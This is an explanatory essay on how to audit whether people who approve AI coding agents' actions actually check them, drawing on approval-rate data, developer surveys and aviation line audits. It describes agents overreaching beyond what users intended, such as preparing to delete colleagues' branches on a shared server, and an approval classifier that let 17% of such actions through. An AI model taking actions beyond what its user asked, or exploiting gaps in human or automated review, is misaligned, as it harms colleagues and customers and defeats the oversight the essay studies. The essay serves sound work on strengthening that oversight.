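# Direct observation and session review of people who approve AI agents' actions

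## Approving an agent's action and scrutinising it

Direct observation and session review are two ways of finding out whether people who approve AI agents' actions check them first. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Many agents stop before some actions and show an approval request, a prompt where a person (the reviewer) allows or refuses the action. The system keeps an approval log of the requests, answers and times, but the log does not record whether the reviewer read anything. In direct observation, someone sits with the reviewer during ordinary work and notes what the reviewer does. In session review, someone later watches a recording of the reviewer's screen. It is an open question whether either method can show the thinking behind a reviewer's decision.

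Most of the published evidence comes from software development. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, gives an example adapted from an internal log of incidents. A developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a program; she keeps some on her own machine, and her team shares others on a server. The agent lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and prepares a command to delete every match. But the developer may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

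Suppose the agent asks for approval. The developer might read the command, notice that it points at the server, list what the pattern matches, find a colleague's unfinished work among the matches and refuse. She might make the same checks, find nothing wrong and approve. She might see "delete" and "branches", think that this is roughly what she asked for, and approve. She might press Enter out of habit, having pressed it forty times since lunch. She might approve in two seconds and be right to, because she went through the same list with her team that morning. Or she might refuse without reading the command, because the prompt came at a bad moment. The four approvals would look the same in the log, apart from a difference of some seconds in timing.

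Scrutinising a request means reading it, working out what it would do, and comparing that with what was intended before deciding. It also means being willing to refuse if the two don't match. Rubber-stamping means approving a request without scrutinising it. By this definition, the developer who took two seconds did scrutinise the request, but the one who refused without reading it did not.

The steps differ in how much evidence they leave. If the whole command fits on the screen, reading it produces at most a pause. If the reviewer has to open the full text, that click is a visible check, meaning an observable act that checking would normally involve. Working out the effect is the easiest step to see when it takes effort, because the reviewer lists the matching branches or looks up an unfamiliar option, though an experienced reviewer may do it in her head. Comparing the effect with the intention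 leaves almost no evidence unless she talks aloud or asks the agent for the reason for the action. Willingness to refuse is visible only when she refuses, and a reviewer who receives only safe requests for a month has no occasion to show it.

Working out what an action will do and judging whether the user intended it are separate skills. Anthropic built a classifier, a second AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in a person's place. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as covered by the user's words. A person can presumably make the same mistake, seeing that a command deletes branches on the server but assuming too quickly that this is what the user meant by "clean up".

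### Approval rates

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

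Call the share of requests that deserve refusal *d*. Say reviewers approve a share *g* of the good requests and a share *b* of the bad ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − *d*) × *g* + *d* × *b*

which is one known number and three unknowns. If 3% of requests deserve refusal and reviewers refuse exactly those, the rate is 97% and the reviewing is perfect. If only 0.5% deserve refusal, and reviewers approve every one of them while turning down 3% of the harmless requests for other reasons, the rate is again 97% and the reviewing is useless. To tell these apart somebody would have to go back and judge the requests.

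The second case is plausible, because people stop agents for many reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they intervene. A misunderstood task or wrong direction was cited by 65%, and a risky or destructive command by only 34%. The question covered all interventions, not just refused requests, but the answers suggest that many refusals have nothing to do with danger.

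The 97% also covers only requests that appeared, and many users have arranged to see fewer. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that skips all permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Users who tire of reading requests may stop receiving them and so drop out of the figure, which would make the remaining reviewers look more careful than users in general.

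An earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. If both figures measure the same thing, the share of refusals fell by more than half. That drop would be equally consistent with reviewers growing careless and with agents proposing fewer bad commands.

Claude Code can write out a plan before it changes anything and ask the user to approve the whole plan. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single commands, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But much of the 39% is probably ordinary drafting, because the negative answer to a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user who picks it goes on to tell the agent what to change. Plans are also written in plain language and come before any work has begun, so rejecting one interrupts nothing. The 39% does show that people read many plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't show that they refuse too few single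 commands. An Anthropic experiment, in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a command made to look plainly dangerous, is better evidence on that question than either rate.

### Which requests still reach a person

In response, Anthropic removed most of the approval requests. Claude Code used to ask by default before every file write and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions before they run, and in July it opened the mode to all users (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions started in auto mode. Large organisations and customers on cloud platforms kept the manual default for some weeks longer. By late November, according to Anthropic, recent versions started interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider, with exceptions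 such as organisations that have applied its configuration for American health-privacy law. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

People can still switch back to manual approval. In auto mode, Claude Code goes on asking about a short list of things:

- actions that match an "ask" rule, which somebody has written to force a prompt for, say, every push to the shared repository;
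- connections to outside services that the organisation has set to ask, and tools marked as needing a person's answer;
- commands it recognises as deleting a critical location, such as the user's whole home directory;
- the first read of a file outside the folders the agent is working in;
- further actions after the classifier has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session, until the user approves one;
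- plans, for those who ask for them.

Which decisions go to people is still changing, and some have moved from the classifier to a person. In September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier decided whether to allow deletions of critical locations. By November, Claude Code instead showed users at a terminal a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refused the command if nobody answered.

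The requests that remain are fewer and, on average, surely riskier than the earlier routine commands, so the 97% figure is weak evidence of how people answer them. Rubber-stamping them is also more dangerous. Plans deserve particular attention in studies of scrutiny, because the first option on the plan prompt normally both approves the plan and starts auto mode, and the reviewer may not look again until the work is done. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on.

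### What reviewers report about themselves

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed people about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. They discarded about two thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. Of the remaining respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Because respondents could qualify through any of the seven types, this figure is higher than the share for any single type, which ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for reaching the internet or connected tools.

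More surprisingly, people who said they review code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. About half the sample said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference well within chance. A code reviewer can compare finished code with the old version, whereas someone approving an action has to predict what it will do, often while busy with another task. Developers who habitually inspected the line-by-line record of changes did report closer review of four types of action, perhaps because the record gave them something concrete to check.

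Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did, so for many of these developers, nobody could later check the agents' actions.

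Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 107 more about permissions. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". In the survey, where respondents could choose several answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look only at the named file or the command. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. Most (76.6%) said they look harder when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges.

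Both studies rely on self-report, as both research teams acknowledge. Admissions of carelessness are probably more reliable than claims of care, since few people falsely claim bad habits to a researcher. Claims of care also vary with the wording. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. One of their interviewees approved an action expecting one thing and watched the agent do another. That person might still have honestly reported reading requests carefully.

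Wu and colleagues point out, though, that approving an action without close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk. They also suggest that some developers may have shifted their attention to the agent's output. In the survey, 57% said they watch the output and step in when needed, which might make up for a quick approval. The survey did not measure attention, so it can't confirm this.

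### Four kinds of evidence

Self-report is the only kind of evidence about scrutiny that comes from asking reviewers directly about the comparison between effect and intention, which they make in their heads. It depends on their memory and candour.

Approval logs can cover every request at almost no cost, and an approval given half a second after a long command appears probably means the person didn't read it. But a logged answer may not be one that the person intended. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, the key combination that switches modes also approves a plan if the user presses it while the plan prompt is open. When a countdown on a critical deletion runs out, the log can show a refusal that no person made.

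A planted test is a harmless request made to look dangerous, inserted to see whether the reviewer refuses it. It directly measures willingness to refuse, because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The result doesn't show how the reviewer reached the decision or, if they approved the request, which step failed.

Observation, live or on a recording, shows what happens between an agent's request and the person's answer. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers over a shared screen for about 40 minutes each as they worked with their own agents on their own tasks. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The study distinguished monitoring, in which the developer follows the agent's reasoning and commands as they appear, from waiting, in which the agent runs and the developer does something else (one participant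 mentioned YouTube). The two would be hard to tell apart in a log. The study followed whole tasks and did not score single approvals. The researchers also asked the developers to think aloud and prompted them when they went quiet, so some of the evidence about the developers' thinking was still self-report, though given during the task rather than afterwards.

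## The case for a trained observer beside the reviewer

Since the 1990s, airlines have sent trained observers into cockpits to see how crews work on ordinary flights. They call the programme the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), where "line" means scheduled flying as opposed to training. Its builders believe that the only way to find out how people do a job is to watch them do it on a normal day. Anyone who wants observers beside the reviewers of AI agents can use the same argument and a method that airlines have tried on thousands of flights.

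Much of the argument concerns the faults of other sources. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, begins with them. Accident investigators see only failures, and they already know the crew's decisions turned out badly. Pilots who report their own incidents leave out the shortcuts everybody takes, because nobody thinks of those as incidents any more. Surveys collect perceptions. Pilots in a simulator follow procedure because they have no schedule to keep. Flight recorders can show that an approach was unstable but not what the crew did beforehand. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations*, wrote that recorder data reliably show "what happens but not why things happen".

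Approval logs and developer surveys both leave gaps. Logs record what a developer approved but not how she checked it, and surveys collect perceptions. A developer who approves a bad command that happens to do no harm is unlikely to find out, let alone report it. An observer in the room would see whether she opened the command, looked up an option, asked a colleague or answered a message halfway through, even on days when nothing went wrong.

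### From Delta's question to a standard method

In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new pilot course in crew resource management (CRM), which covers leadership, communication, sharing out work and checking one another. Managers wanted to know whether pilots used what they had learned on scheduled flights. They had results from simulator sessions and from line checks, in which an examiner assesses a crew on a normal flight, but many thought these were good at exposing a lack of skill and poor at showing how crews usually worked together. So Delta asked psychologists at the University of Texas for help.

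Within three months, a joint team from Delta and the university had watched more than 450 flights from the jump seat, the spare seat in the cockpit (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, 2003). Robert Helmreich, who led the university's group, put the number at 480 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2005). Delta got a picture of its crews' strengths and weaknesses, but Klinect and colleagues give no figure for how much of the course had carried over. After audits at more than ten airlines, ICAO concluded that crew resource management (CRM) in practice was "quite different" from what training departments depicted.

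The early observers mostly rated teamwork. In 1996 the Texas group, working with Continental Airlines, added threats and errors to what observers recorded. (The FAA, the American aviation regulator that funded the research, dates this to 1997.) A threat is something outside the crew's control that they have to manage, such as bad weather, a late change of runway or a controller's mistake. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or the airline intended. For each error, the observer notes whether the crew caught it, made it worse or did not respond, and what happened as a result.

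### How an audit runs

Management and the pilots' union first sign an agreement, and every pilot gets a copy. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that the developers set up to help airlines run audits, will not work without such an agreement. Each side then lists possible observers, and the airline invites the people who appear on both lists. Most are ordinary line pilots. The FAA prefers peers because people "work to the rules" when an auditor is watching, and because a peer knows where to look. The Air Force Safety Center, which runs LOSAs for the United States Air Force, picks experienced people from outside the organisation. These outsiders have less stake in local habits but presumably have to work harder to understand them.

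In the version Klinect and colleagues describe, observers train for five days: two in a classroom, two on trial flights, and one to compare results and agree on how to score them. Before each real observation, the observer asks the crew's permission. If the crew declines, the observer finds another flight without questioning them. Observers record nothing that could identify a crew, and the airline promises not to discipline anyone for what the observers see.

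During the flight the observer makes brief notes in a pocket notebook. Writing them up can take three or four hours. The form has a section for background facts, ratings from 1 to 4 for behaviours such as cross-checking, a worksheet for every threat and every error, and a narrative for each phase of the flight. The developers emphasise the narrative and tell observers to "write the story of the flight, and let us do the coding later", partly because beginners struggle with the codes and partly because analysts can go back to a good story with new questions.

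ICAO prints a sample observation form for a flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. The captain was in a hurry, and the first officer forgot to set the markers on his airspeed indicator. He should have caught this during the checklist before take-off, but he accidentally skipped that item. As the aircraft accelerated down the runway, he noticed and said, "Missed that one." A flight like this would leave no accident report and probably no incident report. Later the crew handled a late change of runway well, and the observer wrote that down too.

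After the observations, a small group from the airline and the pilots' association reviews the entries at a "roundtable". If an observer recorded an error because a pilot omitted a callout, but the airline's manual never required that callout, the group might delete the error. They also correct wrong codes. Analysts then look for patterns, which become targets for change, and the airline works out the remedies. Pilots hear the results, and a second audit two or three years later can show whether anything improved.

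### What observers found in cockpits

ICAO gives figures from an unnamed airline, probably Continental, for 1996 to 1998. Observers recorded errors on 74% of 100 flight segments, with an average of two per segment, and 85% of the errors had no consequences. In 1996 the crews caught only 15% of their own errors. So most errors at that time probably did no harm and went uncorrected by anyone on board. Rubber-stamped approvals may well be similar, since most agent requests are safe and carelessly approving a safe request does no harm.

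The airline then revised its checklists, procedures and training. By 1998 crews were catching 55% of their errors, and checklist errors had fallen from 25% to 15% (ICAO does not say what these are percentages of). Approaches that broke the airline's rules for a stable descent fell from 34.2% to 13.1%, even though the 1998 audit used stricter criteria. Klinect and colleagues quote a Continental manager who reported a 70% reduction in such approaches between 1996 and 2000.

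These before-and-after figures come from an airline that pioneered the method. The method's promoters published them, with no comparison airline. The airline had also taught its crews about error management between the audits, so they may have known what the observers would be looking for. The fall in unstable approaches is the most convincing result, because the airline's flight recorders, which don't depend on an observer's judgement, showed a similar decline.

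Observers also see crews skip procedures on purpose. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant* covers a talk in which James Klinect, by then head of the LOSA Collaborative, drew on more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Crews who deliberately broke procedures were two to three times more likely to make other, unintentional errors or to mismanage threats. The Foundation adds that these crews met about as many threats as others, so harder flights are not the obvious explanation. Skipping one step may lead to other mistakes, or tired and careless crews may do both. Either way, a skipped step is worth recording even when it does no harm.

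Code 206 in ICAO's list of error codes includes an error very close to rubber-stamping, in which a pilot answers a checklist item as "checked" although nobody checked it. A sound recording of that checklist would reveal no error, but someone in the jump seat might see that the pilot never looked at the switch.

*State of the Art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a critical review for the French civil aviation authority, points out a problem with all these counts. Checklist errors are easy to notice, so observers may see them most often even if crews make other errors more often.

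### A form for agent approvals

A form for observing approvals could borrow from LOSA's. In an invented example, an agent has written a 41-line database migration, a script that changes how a database is organised. It copies customers' phone numbers into a new table and then deletes the old column. The agent asks for approval to run it on the live database. Company rules require the reviewer to do four things first. The observer, a developer from another team who also approves agents' actions, has been sitting beside him since the agent began the task.

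| What the rules required | What the observer saw | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole script | He opened the full text and scrolled through all 41 lines in nine seconds | Partly checked |
| Confirm which database the script will change | The name stood at the top of the prompt throughout, so he had no need to click anything | Cannot tell |
| Confirm that a backup finished today | He opened the backup page and put the cursor on the time of the last backup, 03:00 | Checked |
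| Confirm that the migration worked on a test copy | The result was on another page, which he never opened | No visible check |

The rest of the form would be short:

- **Interruptions:** one, a colleague's message, which took 50 seconds.
- **Decision:** approved, 95 seconds after the request appeared.
- **Outcome:** the migration ran without errors.
- **Narrative:** "He went to the script and the backup page without hesitating. Then a colleague messaged him about a meeting. He replied, came back and approved six seconds later. The test result had arrived eight minutes before the request, while I was there, and he didn't look at it then either."

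The reviewer spent more than half of the 95 seconds on the message, but in the approval log the full time would look like a careful decision. The narrative suggests he may also have meant to look at the test result and lost his place, though one case can't establish that.

Each check gets its own rating because a single "partly checked" for the whole approval would hide which part was missing. The ratings must also stay the same whatever happens afterwards, so the test result is still rated as unchecked even though the migration worked.

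A roundtable would then go through the forms with someone who knows the company's rules and systems. If a migration this small didn't need a test, the group would strike out the last row. If it did, and reviewers on thirty other forms had also left the result unopened, the team would change the prompt, in the spirit of LOSA. They could show the test result next to the approve button, or stop the agent from asking until the test had passed.

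### Why "cannot tell" must be a permitted answer

"No visible check" means that the check required doing something the observer would have seen, and the reviewer didn't do it. "Cannot tell" means that the reviewer could have made the check without doing anything visible, or that something blocked the observer's view. The reviewer in the example may have read the database's name in half a second or never looked at it.

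Suppose observers rate that one check in 100 approvals and record 20 as "checked", 30 as "no visible check" and 50 as "cannot tell". If the "checked" and "no visible check" ratings are right, reviewers confirmed the database in between 20% and 70% of cases. The observations don't support a more precise figure. Without the "cannot tell" option, a generous observer would report 70% and a harsh one 20% for the same behaviour.

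ICAO's sample form has a precedent, a box marked "No opportunity to observe" for whether the captain briefed the cabin crew. For errors, though, the observer has to choose a type, and one is intentional non-compliance. On the Los Angeles flight, the crew failed several times to cross-check changes of altitude, and the observer coded this as intentional because of the repetition, which was a guess about what the pilots were thinking. Joseph and Moulin argue that observation alone cannot reliably separate a deliberate omission from a slip. They also warn that expert observers tend to judge others by how they would have done the job themselves. An observer who always reads the database's name might assume that the reviewer did too.

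Joseph and Moulin's remedy is to talk to the pilots afterwards. LOSA's developers and the Air Force Safety Center rule that out, the developers because crews would feel examined and their remarks would colour the data. For approvals, a question at the end of the session ("Which database was that going to?") would probably be worth the risk, because so much of the checking is silent. The reviewer may look more carefully next time if he expects the question, so the observer should ask it after the last approval to be rated. The observer should write the answer beside the original rating without changing the rating.

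Observers could also choose "cannot tell" to avoid marking down a colleague. Requiring a reason, such as "nothing to see" or "second screen out of view", would discourage this.

### Where cockpits and screens differ

Pilots work in pairs and talk. About half of the thirteen behaviours that observers rate on ICAO's form concern things crew members say to each other, such as briefings, stated plans and questions. A reviewer usually sits alone and says nothing, though he sometimes types a question to the agent, which the observer can read. He could also think aloud, as the developers did for Park and colleagues, but then the observer would not see how he ordinarily works.

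LOSA depends on written procedures as well. Observers count most errors by comparing what a crew did with what the airline's manual prescribes. In the migration case, the company had four clear rules, which made the observer's job much easier. If a team had no rules for approving agents' actions, the observer would have to leave the first column of the form empty and rely on personal opinion. Such a team should write rules before bringing in an observer.

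The number and timing of decisions are another difficulty. A flight has a beginning, an end and a few busy periods known in advance. A developer who approves every command might answer a hundred requests in a day, and at two minutes a form the observer would need more than three hours to record them. It would make more sense to record only certain kinds, such as requests to approve deletions, changes to live systems and whole plans. But where an automatic classifier already handles the routine requests, the important ones may be rare and arrive without warning, so an observer could sit through an afternoon without seeing one.

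Many reviewers also work from home, where an observer can't sit beside them. An observer who joins by screen sharing sees one screen and misses the phone, the second monitor and the colleague at the next desk, which are the things an observer in the room was supposed to add. Having to start a call to let the observer in also makes it hard for the reviewer to forget about her.

The method may still transfer. Airlines have extended LOSA to air traffic control, dispatch, maintenance and aircraft loading, according to the FAA, and some of that is screen work. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* describes several years of work on the maintenance and loading versions, including trials with more than 100 technicians and ramp workers. A form for observing approvals would need trials too, and the first drafts would probably have the wrong categories.

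### When the observer should speak

LOSA observers are supposed to behave like a "fly on the wall", but ICAO says that the best ones know when to speak up about a concern "without sounding authoritarian". Klinect and colleagues say that trainers discuss when to speak up at length until everyone is comfortable with it, but neither source gives a rule. An observer in the jump seat has an obvious reason to speak, since he is on the aircraft. Someone watching a reviewer approve a migration is in no danger herself, and the harm would fall on customers or colleagues who never agreed to the study. Her duty to speak should therefore be settled before the session starts.

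Choosing when to step in is harder for this observer than for one in a cockpit. Flight crews often have time to correct an error, so an observer can wait a little to see whether they do. An agent may carry out an action as soon as the reviewer approves it. An observer who speaks before the reviewer decides will never know whether he would have refused, but one who waits for his decision may be too late to stop the action.

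A reasonable rule is for the observer to speak when three things are true: she has a definite reason to think the action is wrong, the damage would be hard to undo or would reach other people, and the reviewer is about to approve. If she had noticed that the script deleted the phone numbers before copying them, she should have stopped him as his cursor moved to the button. "Can we hold that one for a second?" would be enough. For small mistakes that he can reverse himself, she should stay quiet and write them down. During observed sessions, the company could also add a ten-second delay before dangerous actions run, so that the observer could see the decision and still stop the action, though this would make the work slightly less normal.

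The observer shouldn't become a second reviewer. If she checks every script, she will stop watching the reviewer, and he may start relying on her. Because she won't check them all, she will miss some dangerous actions, so the company should not treat her presence as a safeguard.

When the observer does step in, the form needs a separate entry, "observer intervened", with the ratings kept as they were when she spoke. Dropping these cases would remove the worst approvals from the results, and counting them as refusals would credit the reviewer with a decision he never made.

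## The case for recording sessions and reviewing them later

Unlike a live observer, someone who watches a recording can replay the ten seconds before an approval as often as she likes. She can give the clip to a colleague who hasn't seen her ratings and find out whether they agree. She can choose her clips afterwards, so she doesn't have to sit through a quiet afternoon waiting for an important request. But she can't stop a dangerous action, because the agent has already carried it out.

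A reviewer could use the approval log to choose which approvals to watch. She might list last month's 60 approvals of changes to live systems, draw 15 at random and go to the matching times in the recordings. She should draw them before she learns how the actions turned out. Otherwise, like an accident investigator, she will already know which decisions were bad. The recorder's clock and the log's clock must agree closely, since a two-second error could make a file opened before the approval click appear to have been opened after it, or the reverse. Some teams will have no log to match, since few of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log their agents' actions.

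In October 2026 Salerno and colleagues wrote that no one had studied how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise. Their own study relied on self-report, so recording sessions seems an obvious way to observe these decisions. Researchers have begun to record developers working with agents.

### Say, Do, Understand

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, set out a detailed scheme for analysing such recordings, called Say, Do, Understand. "Say" covers what a developer types to the agent, "Do" what happens on the screen, and "Understand" what the developer can explain afterwards. They separate the three because asking an agent to run a test, running one yourself and knowing why it passes are different.

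In March 2026, the researchers recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can work as an agent. The developers worked on a golf competition tracker of about 67,000 lines of code that none of them had seen before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes to build a six-part form for setting up tournaments, and the researchers measured their progress with 136 automated tests. The researchers interviewed the developers after each finished task, and after the unfinished one when time ran out.

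To analyse the video, the researchers put every moment of a session into exactly one of fourteen states. A developer might be:

- reading the task, source code, a web page or Copilot's reply;
- looking at the running program or the browser's developer tools;
- writing a prompt, writing code by hand, running tests or configuring the agent;
- monitoring the agent, or reviewing its output;
- talking to the experimenter, or idle.

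They also counted nine kinds of event that happen in an instant, including approving or rejecting an action the agent has asked to take, undoing one of its steps, and stopping the agent partway through.

Monitoring means watching the agent while it reads files, makes edits and runs commands. Reviewing output means inspecting the changes it made before accepting or rejecting them. A single category for "looking at the agent's work" would hide cases where a developer follows the agent's progress for half an hour but never inspects the result. The scheme has no separate state for reading an approval request, so anyone auditing approvals would have to add one.

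Two researchers independently coded 20% of the video. Their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then divided the remaining recordings between them.

In the interviews, developers answered two questions, one about how they had gone about the task with Copilot and one about how the finished solution worked. The first answer scored 0 if it named no action, 1 if it listed actions without reasons, 2 if it connected some of them, and 3 if it explained the whole process coherently. The second answer scored from 0 for no explanation to 4 for a correct and broad one, with a 1 if it got the central mechanism wrong. Three language models graded each answer, and the majority decided. The models judged the second answer against the code the developer had submitted, so a general account of how such features work was not enough.

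Both questions would work for approvals. After approving a command, a reviewer could explain how they decided and what the command did, and a grader could check the second answer against the command. An answer like "It looked fine" would score 0 on both questions.

One developer, P06, passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding over the first two tasks. P06 told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." About 30% of P06's prompts asked the agent to check its own work. Another developer, P08, passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

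The recording alone would have given only a partial warning about P06. It showed that P06 rarely reviewed the agent's output and spent 11.7% of the session monitoring it. But four other developers monitored for 11.3% of the time on average and scored 8.5 for understanding, so time spent monitoring would not have distinguished P06 from them. Those four reviewed the agent's output more than the rest, yet all scored in the lower half for understanding. An auditor who treated reading code as a sign of understanding would have marked down the five who explained their work best, because they hardly opened the source code. With ten people, any of these patterns could be due to chance.

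Qiao and colleagues note that a recording shows "visible interaction, not thinking". Developers can leave a window open while looking elsewhere, so monitoring time may overstate attention. They can also read without touching the mouse, which means code-viewing time may understate reading. The researchers suggest eye tracking as a partial remedy. Being observed, tiredness, time pressure and failing tests may all have changed how people behaved. The participants all lived in the United States and used one tool on one program, and the researchers don't generalise beyond those conditions.

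A bigger limitation for understanding approvals is that the study summarises each person's whole session and does not analyse the order of events. The scheme counts approvals, but the analysis doesn't connect them to what the developer had looked at just before. P06's zero also doesn't show that P06 approved commands blindly, because the questions were about the finished code.

### Two minutes of an approval

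An auditor can make that connection with a coded timeline. In this invented case, a developer has asked an agent to add PDF invoices to an online shop. The agent asks to install a package, which is ready-made code that someone else published. Some packages are malicious, and some run a script on the developer's computer during installation. The auditor uses the states from Say, Do, Understand and adds "View Request".

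| Time | On the screen | Code | What the auditor can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:14 | The agent edits files; the cursor stays still | Monitor Agent Execution | The agent's work was in view |
| 0:14–0:21 | A one-line request to install the package appears | View Request | She had seven seconds to read it |
| 0:21–0:46 | She types the package's name into the public registry and scrolls to its publisher and download count | View Web | She looked the package up before deciding |
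| 0:46–0:58 | She searches the project's list of packages for "pdf" | View Code | She looked for a package the project already had |
| 0:58–1:19 | The request is on the screen again and nothing moves | View Request or Idle | Nothing about scrutiny: she may have been thinking, or on her phone |
| 1:19 | She clicks "approve" | Approve Agent Action (event) | She approved 65 seconds after the request |
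| 1:19–1:35 | The installation runs | Monitor Agent Execution | The installation was in view |
| 1:35–1:52 | She opens the list of changes and scrolls through the new packages | Review Agent Output | She inspected the result, too late to stop an installation script |
| 1:52–2:00 | She types "why did this add 14 other packages?" | Write Prompt | She had noticed the extra packages |

Several entries in the last column depend on details that the codes leave out. "View Web" would be the right code even if she had looked up a package whose name differed by one letter. The auditor can pause the recording and compare the name she typed with the name in the command, which an observer in the room would struggle to do.

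The timeline also shows how a respectable agreement score can mislead. Suppose one coder marks the 21 motionless seconds as View Request, a second marks them as Idle, and they agree about everything else. The formula for Krippendorff's alpha is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the share of units on which the coders disagree and *D*ₑ is the share on which they would disagree by chance, given how often each code occurs. If each second is a unit, *D*ₒ is 21/120, or 0.175, and *D*ₑ is about 0.834. That makes alpha 0.79, almost exactly what Qiao and colleagues reached. But all the disagreement falls between the request and the approval. For those 65 seconds alone, alpha is only 0.55. An audit of approvals should therefore report agreement for that interval separately.

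### Asking the person in the recording

The developer could say what she was doing in those 21 seconds. In retrospective labelling, people replay their own session and name what they were doing at each moment. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Reading Between the Lines* with 21 programmers using an early version of Copilot, which only suggested code as they typed.

Each programmer worked on a task for up to 20 minutes while software recorded the screen. The software split the recording into segments at each point where Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer responded to one. Within minutes of finishing, the programmer watched each segment on a loop and pressed a button to label it with one of twelve states. These included checking a suggestion, "Not Thinking", and "Deferring Thought For Later", which meant accepting a suggestion before fully checking it and planning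 to check it later. An observer would struggle to tell these three states apart from a motionless screen.

The programmers supplied 3,137 labels, roughly one for every five seconds of work. They pressed "I don't know" another 353 times, but 244 of those came from two people whose video was unclear for long stretches. So most people felt able to say what they had been doing. Their labels could still have been wrong, and nobody else can check what they were thinking.

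Programmers often checked code after they had accepted it. When they put off thinking about a suggestion, they checked it immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time. Including those later checks raised the average checking time for deferred suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15. If the researchers had ended each clip when the programmer accepted the suggestion, they would have missed most of this checking and mistaken some postponed checks for rubber-stamping.

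An auditor of agent approvals should keep watching after the reviewer clicks approve, but should count a later check only if the reviewer could still have undone the action. Programmers who accepted a suggestion from the early Copilot could correct the text in the file afterward, whereas an approved deletion or payment may be impossible to undo.

Retrospective labelling would probably work less well in an ordinary workplace. The programmers were volunteers who received a $50 gift card and had little reason to avoid the "Not Thinking" button, but a reviewer who suspects that his manager will see the labels has a good reason to avoid it. Mozannar and colleagues thought it critical that people label their sessions within minutes, so asking on Friday about Tuesday's approvals would mostly produce guesses. They also acknowledge that people may use the labels differently. It would help if an outsider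 coded the clip first, the reviewer labelled it separately, and the two then discussed only the places where they differ.

### Video in operating rooms and cockpits

Some hospitals already compare recordings with official records, using a system called the Operating Room Black Box that captures sound, video and patient data together. Expert raters and software analyse the recordings later, so nobody has to take notes in the room, according to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, a case study from the Ottawa Hospital.

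*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used the system to study 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital in Copenhagen. Staff were supposed to go through 28 safety items aloud at three points in each operation, while a nurse ticked them off in the patient's electronic record. The records showed 89% of items completed, but the researchers counted only 47% on the video. Nurses had ticked "presentation of team" in 43 operations, but the researchers heard the team introduce themselves at the right moment in only three. In 31 operations the record showed nearly every item in the opening part as complete, which looks as if nurses were ticking the whole list out of habit.

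The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the prescribed time, so the gap does not show that staff skipped half the safety checks. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the device that measures blood oxygen, but usually silently, so the researchers scored those items as not completed. Teams counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early, so that item scored 42%. The video is good evidence that teams did not use the checklist as intended, but much weaker evidence about which checks they made. An auditor of screen recordings would also mark completed checks as missed if she required a visible act for every check and had no "cannot tell" rating.

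It is less clear that recording makes surgery safer. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a French survey, notes that early adopters report fewer errors, disruptions and distractions. Hospitals that chose to install the system may have been improving in other ways too.

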